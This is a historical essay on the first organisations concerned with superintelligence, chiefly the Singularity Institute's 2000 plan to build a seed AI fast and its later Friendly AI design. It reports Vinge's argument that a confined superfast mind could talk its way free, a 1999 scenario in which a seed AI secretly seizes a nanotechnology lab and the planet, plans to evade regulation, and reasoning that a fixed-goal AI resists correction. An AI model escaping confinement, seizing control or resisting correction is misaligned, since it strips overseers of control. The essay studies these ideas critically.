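# What the first organisations concerned with superintelligence said they were for, and what they did

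## The organisations, their origins and the records they left

Between 2000 and 2014, four small organisations began working on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in Atlanta in 2000 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at the University of Oxford in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area in 2014. Only the Singularity Institute was devoted solely to this subject, while the others treated it as one of several developments that could end human history or change it beyond recognition.

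These organisations were concerned with what is usually called superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who later became FHI's director, used the word in the title of a late-1990s essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which tried to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, based on the growth of computing power.

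### Founders, money and size

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was twenty, wrote about AI and held no academic post. The Atkinses were internet entrepreneurs. The first money came from individuals, including Brian Atkins. Within a fortnight of the incorporation, he told a mailing list that he gave to both the new institute and an older one concerned with nanotechnology, "hedging my bets I guess". Yudkowsky added a disclaimer that the institute could not yet legally ask for donations. The exchange survives in *Re: Ebola* (Lorrey, 2000), a reply by another subscriber who thought Yudkowsky needed to learn how to play the game.

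The institute had no staff in the ordinary sense. Several people had advised against hiring any employees, and Yudkowsky (2000) asked in *Research Fellowship rules?* what paperwork he would need to work as a fellow instead. He wrote that a project with several programmers was still some way off. The institute became tax-exempt in April 2001 and gained an executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to seek major donors to match $10,000 in gifts for Yudkowsky's work. Fundraising stayed small until the winter of 2005–06, when the investor Peter Thiel led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000.

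Oxford set up FHI in June 2005 as part of a new interdisciplinary school funded by James Martin, a writer on computing and the future. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four researchers who joined Bostrom during 2006: Anders Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. They held university posts, several of them in ethics, and did not have to raise money month by month from strangers on a mailing list.

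CSER, in Cambridge, and FLI, in Boston, came later and shared people with the earlier organisations. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, founded CSER, and Tallinn provided its first funding. He had already lent his name to a $125,000 fundraising challenge for the Singularity Institute in December 2010. He also founded FLI with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student. Max Tegmark had written a paper with Bostrom on doomsday catastrophes in 2005. FLI relied on volunteers at first. In 2015 it received its first very large gift, $10 million from Elon Musk for research on AI safety.

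### The setting: extropians and nanotechnologists

The older part of this network grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Its best-organised American branch was the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell formed in 1990. The institute's president described its aims and work in a closing letter to members, *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006). The institute had set out to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, encourage debate about improving the human condition, and build a culture of activists who would carry the ideas to the public. It produced a journal, five conferences and two email lists. The board then voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission essentially complete.

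The Extropians list mattered more than the journal for what came after. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met there, and in September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a two-week debate about the Singularity on the list. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, thirteen of whom did. The invitees included Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, More and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, seven years before FHI opened.

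The other important related organisation was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson in 1986 to prepare the world for machines that build things atom by atom. Atkins also gave to this older institute. He hedged his giving because he thought defences against nanotechnology and biological weapons would probably not work, so it might be better to skip that stage and go straight to superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate at Foresight and timed one of his technical papers for its gathering in May 2000.

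Yudkowsky had also studied both organisations as models. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the list who had founded them, how large the first group was, where the early funders came from, what the volunteers did and what the charters contained, adding, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know." Ten months later he had his own institute. It adopted their legal form and their habit of working through mailing lists, but it also aimed to build a mind, which neither of them did.

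### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The reasoning behind that ambition goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good gave that condition half a sentence and spent longer on B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television that nobody needs a machine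 with a man's intelligence when there is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. Despite his certainty about the explosion, he gave no reason why each improvement should make the next one easier to find.

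Good later suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from holding the machines back. He wrote this in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wrote the note for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there, and Barrat obtained it from Good's assistant after Good died. The founders of 2000 almost certainly knew only the original, hopeful version.

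Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name and raised most of the alarm about it. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of writings, dates his first printed use of the idea to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine. He set it out in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He called the event a singularity because beyond it "our models must be discarded". He objected that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confining it would fail, because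 a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Strict built-in rules would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour, and bans would only ensure that someone else built it first. Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen if single neurons turned out to do far more computing than most people believed.

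Vinge argued that people could not stop the event, but that they had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". For anyone who accepted the rest of the essay, establishing those conditions was the only thing left for an organisation to do. The Singularity Institute's founders followed the essay only in part. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, but the institute pursued AI.

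The Singularity Institute's account of the Singularity combined ideas from Vinge and Good. A blog post, *The Singularity Institute* (2004), preserves a passage from the institute's website that defines the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, whether by enhancing brains, linking them to computers or building AI. The passage then draws on Vinge for the comparison with a black hole, where models break down, and on Good for the idea of smart minds creating smarter minds in a snowball effect. Other people use the word more loosely for technological change that keeps accelerating. Vinge quoted a remark by John von Neumann from the 1950s and noted that it had this looser sense.

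The institute added the idea of seed AI. In a notice on Foresight's website, Yudkowsky (2001) described it as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each gain in a system's intelligence makes it better at producing the next. A seed AI can start well below human level, so long as it understands its own design well enough to begin improving it. Good's explosion, by contrast, starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, and he guessed that simulating a brain's neurons might cost a hundred billion dollars. If a much less capable program could start the process, a handful of people with little money could at least imagine writing it.

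### What the records can prove

Anyone studying what these organisations were for has to rely on documents whose content depended partly on the intended reader.

Founding plans are the frankest records. Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000 to three mailing lists of people who largely shared his outlook, and told them he intended to spend his life making the future it described real. The plan is good evidence of what he wanted that day, but weaker evidence about the institute, which was founded seven months later, after which he marked much of the plan as obsolete. Mailing-list messages have similar strengths because they are dated and unpolished, but their writers were often thinking aloud.

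The organisations wrote their websites for possible donors and volunteers, and could rewrite them without leaving a trace. *The Plan to Singularity* referred readers who wanted to know what the Singularity was to a page called "An Introduction to the Singularity". In October 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* that two new pages had replaced it and that it was now offline. A saved copy of such a site can show how the organisation wished to appear at a given date.

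Form 990 is the annual return that American charities file with the tax authority. The charity states its primary exempt purpose on the form, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. The public can read these returns, so the Foresight Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 carries a printed warning to leave out Social Security numbers. From 2000 to 2006 the Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where Friendly means, roughly, having goals designed to be benevolent. The wording was identical in all seven years, which may reflect a constant aim or may only mean that someone copied the previous year's entry.

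The figures on the same form are less likely to be filled in by habit. Reinhart (2011), an outsider who had never given the institute money, went through its returns in *SIAI—An Examination* and found that a few large donors, Thiel above all, supplied most of its income. Reinhart still had to get the amount of Thiel's 2006 gift from a conversation with the institute. Accounts can show that money went on salaries or a conference, but not what a salaried researcher spent the year thinking about.

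FHI issued a "Bimonthly Progress Report", whose first three issues came out in April, July and October 2006. Reports of this kind leave out unfinished work. They list workshops, papers and appointments, so they are a better record of what an organisation produced than of its purpose.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) sets out what the institute would do if fundraising held steady and what it would add if fundraising grew by $500,000. Donors usually read such plans, which show at most what an organisation intended to do. The plan calls the institute the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which was defensible only because FHI also studied other risks. Its unflattering details are more convincing. It mentions recurring cash-flow trouble over payroll and event rents, and lists publishing audited accounts among the things still to do.

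The last kind of record is recollection, which benefits from hindsight. MIRI now writes on its website that the founders' goal in 2000 was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. This seems to conflict with the tax return for 2000, which already uses the word "Friendly". But a charity completes its return after the year has closed, so this one was written in 2001 at the earliest, and in April 2001 Yudkowsky was releasing a first draft of the long *Creating Friendly AI*. The return therefore cannot show what the three founders had in mind in July 2000. The recollection deserves some credit because it is awkward for MIRI, which now wants AI development to stop. It is still a memory compressed into two sentences, however, and the messages and plans written at the time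 are better evidence.

Three questions remain to be answered from these records. What did the organisations say they were for, and what did they mean by it? How did their few people spend their time and their donors' money? And how did they picture machine intelligence, which they expected to grow very fast, pulling away from human intelligence, which they thought was barely changing?

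## The goal of bringing about the Singularity

The Singularity Institute grew out of a plan to cause the Singularity soon. Yudkowsky was recruiting for that aim more than a year before the institute existed. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he invited members of the Extropians list to join a smaller one for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Members of the new list could trade business ideas, web space and news of projects, but had to keep any debate about whether a future was desirable in principle on the Extropians list.

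*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000), first published on 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". An older definition had covered anyone who thought technological progress would cause a singularity. The new one excluded people who held such beliefs without acting on them, and people who wanted a private Singularity, in which one person gains superhuman powers and leaves everyone else behind. A Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, provided she expected to die too.

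*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published on the same day, defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to avert a catastrophe and to decide what should happen next. It defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought a war that killed billions would probably be at least a partial failure.

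*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, quotes a message he wrote in March 1999. He said that from an altruistic point of view he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush only because every year of delay gave humanity another chance to wipe itself out, and he put its chance of surviving at 30% or less.

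### The argument for 2010

He feared Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, whose machines could build copies of themselves. He expected its military use to kill most people and perhaps everything alive. He thought a mind well beyond the human level could prevent this, and that AI was the quickest way to make one. AI therefore had to arrive before nanotechnology, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message announcing the plan, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

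He gave these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely outcome. He derived them from what he called "Current Rate No Singularity", the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list arrived first to speed it up. He called the figures best guesses.

| Technology | Expected year at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
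| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (moving a human mind onto a computer) | 2040 |

On these figures, AI would arrive a decade too late. Yudkowsky had already written in *Re: IA vs. AI*, in August 1999, that if he imagined the future without himself in it, "I get nanowar before AI before uploading." He chose to accelerate AI because it was the first desirable item in that sequence, and because he thought it was easier than uploading to speed up with money and effort.

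Yudkowsky called this way of choosing "navigation". An action's value is the sum, over all possible futures, of each future's probability given that action multiplied by how good that future would be. He gave the example of one action that leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%, and another for which the probabilities are 20% and 45%. If the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*x* and everything else is worth 0, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3*x* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*x*. The second is better whenever *x* is greater than one half, so a person who fears nanowar enough should accept a slightly smaller chance of the Singularity to make nanowar less likely. Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic, and he thought it enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten.

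### Would nanotechnology destroy the world?

Yudkowsky thought the Cold War never became a nuclear war because nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that nanoweapons lacked. He expected powerful organisations to race for the military uses of nanotechnology, shut everyone else out, and then turn to blackmail or attack. He forecast that this would probably end in extinction, but admitted that he found the descent into war difficult to picture. He could find no account of the stages the technology would pass through, or of how long its software would take to write.

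Other subscribers doubted the forecast. Billy Brown, replying in March 1999 in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, gave humanity "a very good chance" of surviving advanced technology even without an early seed AI, because he expected changes gradual enough for people to cope with. Brown still wanted to go faster, but his reason was that people would keep dying until someone achieved practical immortality. A subscriber who signed himself den Otter became Yudkowsky's most persistent critic. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), he called nanoweapons "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and thought Yudkowsky overrated them and underrated the threat from superintelligences, which the list called Powers. He proposed settling on Mars before the trouble started.

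Yudkowsky dismissed Mars as impractical, but nine months later the plan included refuges in space. If nanotechnology came first, the priority would be using it to launch "survival stations" that could sustain a fraction of humanity indefinitely. He also proposed designing a crude seed AI in advance, to run on the very fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, where brute-force search might make up for its lack of intelligence. He suggested leaving a record of AI research in Australia for the survivors in case the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war.

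Yudkowsky's critics were right about the timing. He had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and nobody built a self-replicating assembler in those years. In March 1999 he told the list that the most realistic date for nanowar was before 2015. The missed dates don't show that the danger was imaginary, but the case for 2010 depended on it coming early.

### Could a superintelligence prevent it?

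The plan assumed that a transhuman mind would have the power to stop a war. In October 1999, Yudkowsky had described how it might get that power in *>H: The next 100 months*, a timeline of what he hoped would happen. In the timeline, the institute runs a seed AI on 8 January 2008, using the world's spare computing time, which people by then donate to charity on the eighth of every month. The institute's press release avoids the word "Singularity". At nine in the morning, Eastern time, the AI begins rewriting itself completely. At ten it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and makes an assembler, whose copies have spread through the atmosphere by eleven. The Singularity happens at two in the afternoon, with "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic."

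In this story, the AI prevents a nanotechnological war by getting the technology first and leaving nobody able to fight one. Getting it first was crucial because, as Yudkowsky had argued on the list in September in *Re: Transhuman Beach Party*, great power is omnipotence only when nothing opposes it, and once other people have the same technology "it becomes a war of the gods". This also means that a single machine would control the planet before most people knew it existed. The plan kept the secrecy but dropped the donated computers, largely because using them would have made the project public and an easy target for protest and regulation.

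### Was AI the quickest route?

Den Otter's rival proposal was for a wealthy group to upload themselves all at once, so that no member could get ahead of the others. In a reply to Lorrey in March 1999, he argued that even the most benevolent person might become a murderous Power and that nobody should trust anyone else to go first. Yudkowsky objected that uploading would need tiny machines working inside a living brain, and that weapons that work in the open air would come first because they are much easier to make. He also argued, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* in March 2000, that the group's members could not all advance at the same pace. The first person able to rewrite his own source code would become the only Power, so each member of a group of a thousand had at most one chance in a thousand of being that person.

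This is a good argument against uploading but a much weaker one against milder kinds of enhancement, some of which his own figures placed at the same date as AI or earlier. Vinge had thought amplifying human intelligence was the easier route. Yudkowsky preferred AI mainly because of how he judged the state of the field. He counted only one earlier attempt to build an actual mind, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised its own rules of thumb and had done well at games and at designing computer chips. "There is no long history of failure to contend with," he wrote. He believed the ideas he already had were enough to finish the work, and that his plan did not depend on finding another genius.

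In October 2000 Andrew Lias wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident dates, and that a runaway growth in intelligence might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Eugene Leitl, who quotes the message in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (2000), thought this too harsh. He expected the probability to peak slightly after 2020 and said he would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050. Even his estimate put the likeliest date at least ten years after Yudkowsky's deadline. In August 1999 the programmer Hal Finney had told Yudkowsky, who quotes him in *Re: >H RE: Present dangers to transhumanism*, that many subscribers did not accept the scenario of a runaway AI at all.

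### Would it act well?

Yudkowsky openly accepted the risk that a superintelligence might kill everyone, which could make winning the race as bad as losing it. In March 1999 he told the list that how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but that this chance was ten times larger than that of all the other happy outcomes put together. In January 2000 den Otter argued that, without evidence, they had to assume a 50% chance of AI causing human extinction. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!"

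Yudkowsky could be so relaxed about the odds because he thought people would have to face them eventually. If AI arrives before nanotechnology, hurrying succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a superintelligence built now would treat people well. Waiting succeeds with probability *q* × *r*, where *q* is the chance that humanity survives nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help and *r* is the chance that a later superintelligence would treat people well. If *r* is no higher than *p*, hurrying is better however small *p* is. This is why he could advise den Otter to create an AI Power as fast as possible "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

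The argument fails if people can use the extra time to make a good outcome more likely. When *q* is one half, waiting is better if it more than doubles the chance that the superintelligence treats people well. In 1999 Yudkowsky saw little reason to think waiting would do this, because he did not believe that builders controlled how a superintelligence behaved. He reasoned that if morality is objective, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover it as it discovers other facts, and act on it, which might or might not be good for people. In the same message as the coin flip, he said that if the resources humans use would do more good elsewhere, he would commit suicide to free up his share. He assumed that a superintelligence would do what was right, and the coin flip was about whether that included keeping humans alive.

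Den Otter did not believe in objective morality. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (den Otter, 2000), he argued that goals always belong to someone, and that any mind with goals must survive to pursue them, so it will seek control over its surroundings and treat other minds as threats. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had produced bias towards oneself, and that an AI would not share this bias. Den Otter also asked how Yudkowsky had arrived at a 30% chance of success, and Yudkowsky admitted pulling the figure "out of thin air". They later agreed on a range of 10% to 70%, and den Otter remarked that a patient facing an operation with those odds would want the cryonics team standing by.

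The satirical EA Forum post attacks this use of invented probabilities. It multiplies 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives by a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving them and gets a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, it concludes that donors should spend $3 quadrillion on building friendly AI before the nanobots arrive. Yudkowsky never relied on such tiny odds, so the satire does not refute him. But he did compare several possible futures using numbers he had made up, and the comparison favoured speed only because he rated the alternatives so low.

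By March 2000 Yudkowsky had a second answer in case morality was not objective. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he proposed a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would follow instructions that it had no reason to abandon, offer everyone the chance to upload, and stop them from harming one another. Den Otter asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He called the idea Russian roulette, acceptable only as a last resort when grey goo, the list's name for runaway replicating machines, was already consuming the planet. He later suggested building between three and ten AIs that would act only on a majority vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky wanted a single AI. He argued that a person who upgraded himself could go wrong just as easily, and that a seed AI was at least designed to cope with change.

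The Sysop idea undermined the case for hurrying, because if the Sysop's instructions mattered, its builders could get them wrong, and spending time on them might improve the odds. Yudkowsky took up that problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In December 2004 he told the SL4 mailing list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", meaning superintelligences. In his 1999 messages he was less confident than this recollection suggests, and had already put the chance of good treatment at one half. On his website he later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

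### From the argument to a list of tasks

*The Plan to Singularity* also set out a work programme. Yudkowsky believed a mind was "simply too complex" for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted an industry to do most of the work. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and change, and companies would then adopt it for their own reasons.

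Yudkowsky meant to build this core, called Aicore, from modules that each dealt with one domain, such as chess or a company's cash flow. A module would let the program represent things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how they served a purpose, and invent designs of its own. The first version would be unable to alter itself, and he expected to write it in an existing language, Python.

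Flare was a planned programming language for the later stages. Programs, data and the state of a running program would all be stored as XML, a general format for labelled data, so that a programmer or an AI could annotate any part of them. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for discussing it.

He planned to sell the early AI as a tool for writing and debugging software. Information technology accounted for half of all American capital spending, so even a modest saving would attract companies, which would add their improvements to the shared code. A program that understood source code would also be a step towards one that could rewrite itself. He also wanted to encourage software that used enormous amounts of computing power, so that chip makers would keep investing.

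Money was the scarcest resource. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had written that "presently being a Singularitarian is about money", and had promised to relax the entry standards of his mailing list for "any random millionaire" who showed some interest. The plan estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, with $300,000 within reach so that the project could last three years. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually supply most of the money, because even charities that solicit small gifts typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors. He thought three part-time volunteers could begin without money, but very slowly.

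Yudkowsky saw regulation as a threat because it would delay the project. He thought a complete ban on AI research unlikely in the United States, but he wanted the project to be ready to fight restrictions or evade them. It should keep copies of its work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI altogether, the programmers might have to hide their identities and work in secret. He preferred that only a technically minded minority take an interest in the Singularity, though he doubted that this could last. This was consistent with his belief that the world would end if AI came late, but it gave the people who would bear the risk no say in it.

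### What the institute did with the plan

Yudkowsky had hoped that someone else would found the institute, because he thought his personality unsuited to it, but he became one of its three founders in July 2000. By October, according to the copy of its website quoted in the EA Forum post, the institute said it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence". Its best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending on funding. The year 2010, which nine months earlier had been the deadline for beating nanotechnology, was now also a forecast of when the work would be done.

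In a note he added to the plan after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open-source software and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, with the old strategy as a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in May 2000 in the second version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. It now seemed possible to build one with fewer resources.

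This reversed the original plan's central claim that no single project had the resources to build a mind. Yudkowsky cited a design document as the reason for the change, but no working program. The new approach also suited the institute because it had few donors and no programmers to help it lead an industry.

The Singularity Institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Americans could now deduct their donations, and added, "And the world moves just a little closer to the horizon..." In his notice to the Foresight Institute, he wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first transhuman AI. Its more modest work at the time was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and beginning to promote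 Friendly AI to other projects.

The institute did start one of the tasks in the plan, launching the Flare language as an open-source project on 23 July 2001. Yudkowsky had described its first version as the easiest and most conventional item on his timeline. He had said that he could hand it to somebody else and that it was "not on the critical path" to the Singularity. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, two years before the earlier of its two target dates.

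## Friendly AI as a goal

By 2001 the Singularity Institute had decided that the mind it wanted to build had to be Friendly. Yudkowsky explained the word in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document he published on 15 June 2001.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI capable of "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", from one running a city's traffic to a superintelligence in charge of a solar system. The definition left open how the AI worked inside, but Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because such a method would fail once the AI improved. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's article for the public on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, simplified the definition to actions that are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity".

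Yudkowsky thought he could start without an exact account of what is good. He wrote that the programmers had at least one definite target as long as 95% of people agreed that an AI wiping out humanity would be bad. His working model was "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI would avoid causing pain, death or alteration that a person did not want, and would try to do what people asked of it. Under this model, death might be wrong only because someone did not want to die. *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list in June 2002, called this "the best model of morality Yudkowsky-2001 could come up with".

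Unlike an obedient AI, a Friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. Yudkowsky looked forward to an AI that would decline to target people with cigarette advertisements, and to another that would work on defences against nanotechnology but not on weapons. He compared a mere tool to a toaster oven, which blindly toasts bread or sets it on fire.

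Yudkowsky also rejected fixed rules such as the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A rule against ever killing a human would forbid a doctor to give a dying patient a lethal injection, even at the patient's informed request. No list of rules could cover every situation. He also thought that people who proposed unbreakable rules were picturing an AI that secretly wanted to break them. If an AI far cleverer than its makers did want to break the rules, they would not stop it: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In July 2001 Yudkowsky asked people to stop using the word "programmed" about Friendliness. Anders Sandberg wondered what else to call deliberately making friendliness the AI's highest goal.

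The institute wanted an AI that would help people, above all against the dangers of other technologies. It thought harmlessness alone was too modest a goal because, as Yudkowsky observed, a being with absolute power that never used it would, for practical purposes, not exist.

### How the goal system would work

Yudkowsky divided the task into three problems: content, or building an AI that makes a particular decision correctly; acquisition, or building one that can learn to do so; and structure, or building one that wants to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He also thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the AI had to be able to repair them. In an email to the journalist Declan McCullagh, which Leitl (2001) forwarded as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he explained that his draft was 740 kilobytes long because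 any fool could design something that worked as long as nothing went wrong.

The design starts from a single highest goal, or supergoal, which is Friendliness. Everything else the AI pursues is a subgoal, desirable only to the extent that the AI expects it to serve Friendliness. The entry on *Creating Friendly AI* at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives self-improvement as an example. The AI would value becoming cleverer only as a way of being Friendly, so it would not weigh safety against it. Something that leads to a desirable subgoal is not automatically desirable itself. If C usually leads to B, and B usually leads to the supergoal, but C never leads to the supergoal, the AI should want B and be indifferent to C.

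The AI also treats its own idea of Friendliness as uncertain. It takes programmers' statements about what is Friendly as sensory data, like an instrument reading. Yudkowsky explained the reason more clearly in 2004. An AI that can modify itself and has a fixed goal will not let anyone change that goal, because it would then achieve less of it. It would defend the goal even if the programmers had made a mistake in it. An AI that regards its present goal as a best guess about something else has a reason to accept corrections.

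Finally, the AI models the process that created it, including its programmers' reasons for what they told it. It can then give less weight to a statement made for a bad reason.

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. In his example, a Dexter programmer tells a traffic-control AI that driving on the right is safer. With no other evidence, the AI assigns a 90% probability that keeping right saves 1,000 lives a year and a 10% probability that it loses 1,000. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 800 lives a year, so the AI sends the cars to the right. It then studies accident records, which lower the 90% to 5%. The same calculation now gives 50 − 950, a loss of 900 lives a year, and the AI moves the traffic to the left. It can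 do this without anyone finding the programmer's error or rewriting a rule, because keeping right was only a subgoal that depended on the belief that it saved lives.

A mistake about the supergoal itself is harder to correct. If the programmer had said that the deaths of Sinisters do not matter, no accident record could prove him wrong. The AI would have to trace the statement to his loyalty to a faction and decide that this was a bad reason for making it. Yudkowsky expected programmers to be able to teach this, because they already disapprove of unconscious prejudice. He also expected a seed AI to be better at spotting its own prejudices than people are at spotting theirs, since it could read its own source code.

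This works only if the AI already has a sound standard for telling good reasons from bad ones. If the programmers gave it a faulty standard, it might examine its own faults and approve of them. Yudkowsky's answer was to base Friendliness on the mental processes that all humans use to form their moral views, instead of on any one person's philosophy. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, noted in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what their minds have in common from what is peculiar to each. Only a superintelligence could do that. Until then, the AI would be learning from values that its programmers had chosen, and *Creating Friendly AI* set no rigorous standard for those. This is a good objection, because an AI is least able to notice a mistake at that early stage.

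### What the institute asked of other projects

The institute could not assume that it would build the first such AI, so it also tried to influence others who might. On 14 June 2001 it published the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, compares them to the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines for nanotechnology. Foresight had recommended, for example, that a self-replicating device keep its blueprint encrypted, so that any copying error would scramble the blueprint.

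The Guidelines recommended features for an AI's design, including some that projects might need to build in early so that they could add the rest later. According to Hibbard, several of these recommendations concerned how an AI should learn its own supergoal. They covered changes to the goal's content, what the AI should count as valid or good, its programmers' intentions, and the possibility that it was mistaken. One was that an AI should be able to model the causes of its own creation.

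Yudkowsky wanted compliance to remain voluntary. An inspector could check whether a device encrypted its blueprint, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves about their motives. He thought a law requiring Friendliness would be like a law requiring well-organised code, which a bad programmer could satisfy by writing code that only looked organised. He also expected Congress to choose something like Asimov's Laws. He preferred informal pressure, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well.

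He predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI needed, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. But he made an exception for a world with enough computing power to breed an AI by directed evolution. Friendliness would then take most of the effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, "but not a hundred".

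Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was wrong to rely on researchers, because corporations and governments would own the largest machines and set their AIs' goals to serve profit or power, whatever the researchers preferred. He also thought loose terms such as "valid" and "good" would let these owners claim to be following the Guidelines. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation, including an agency to monitor AI development.

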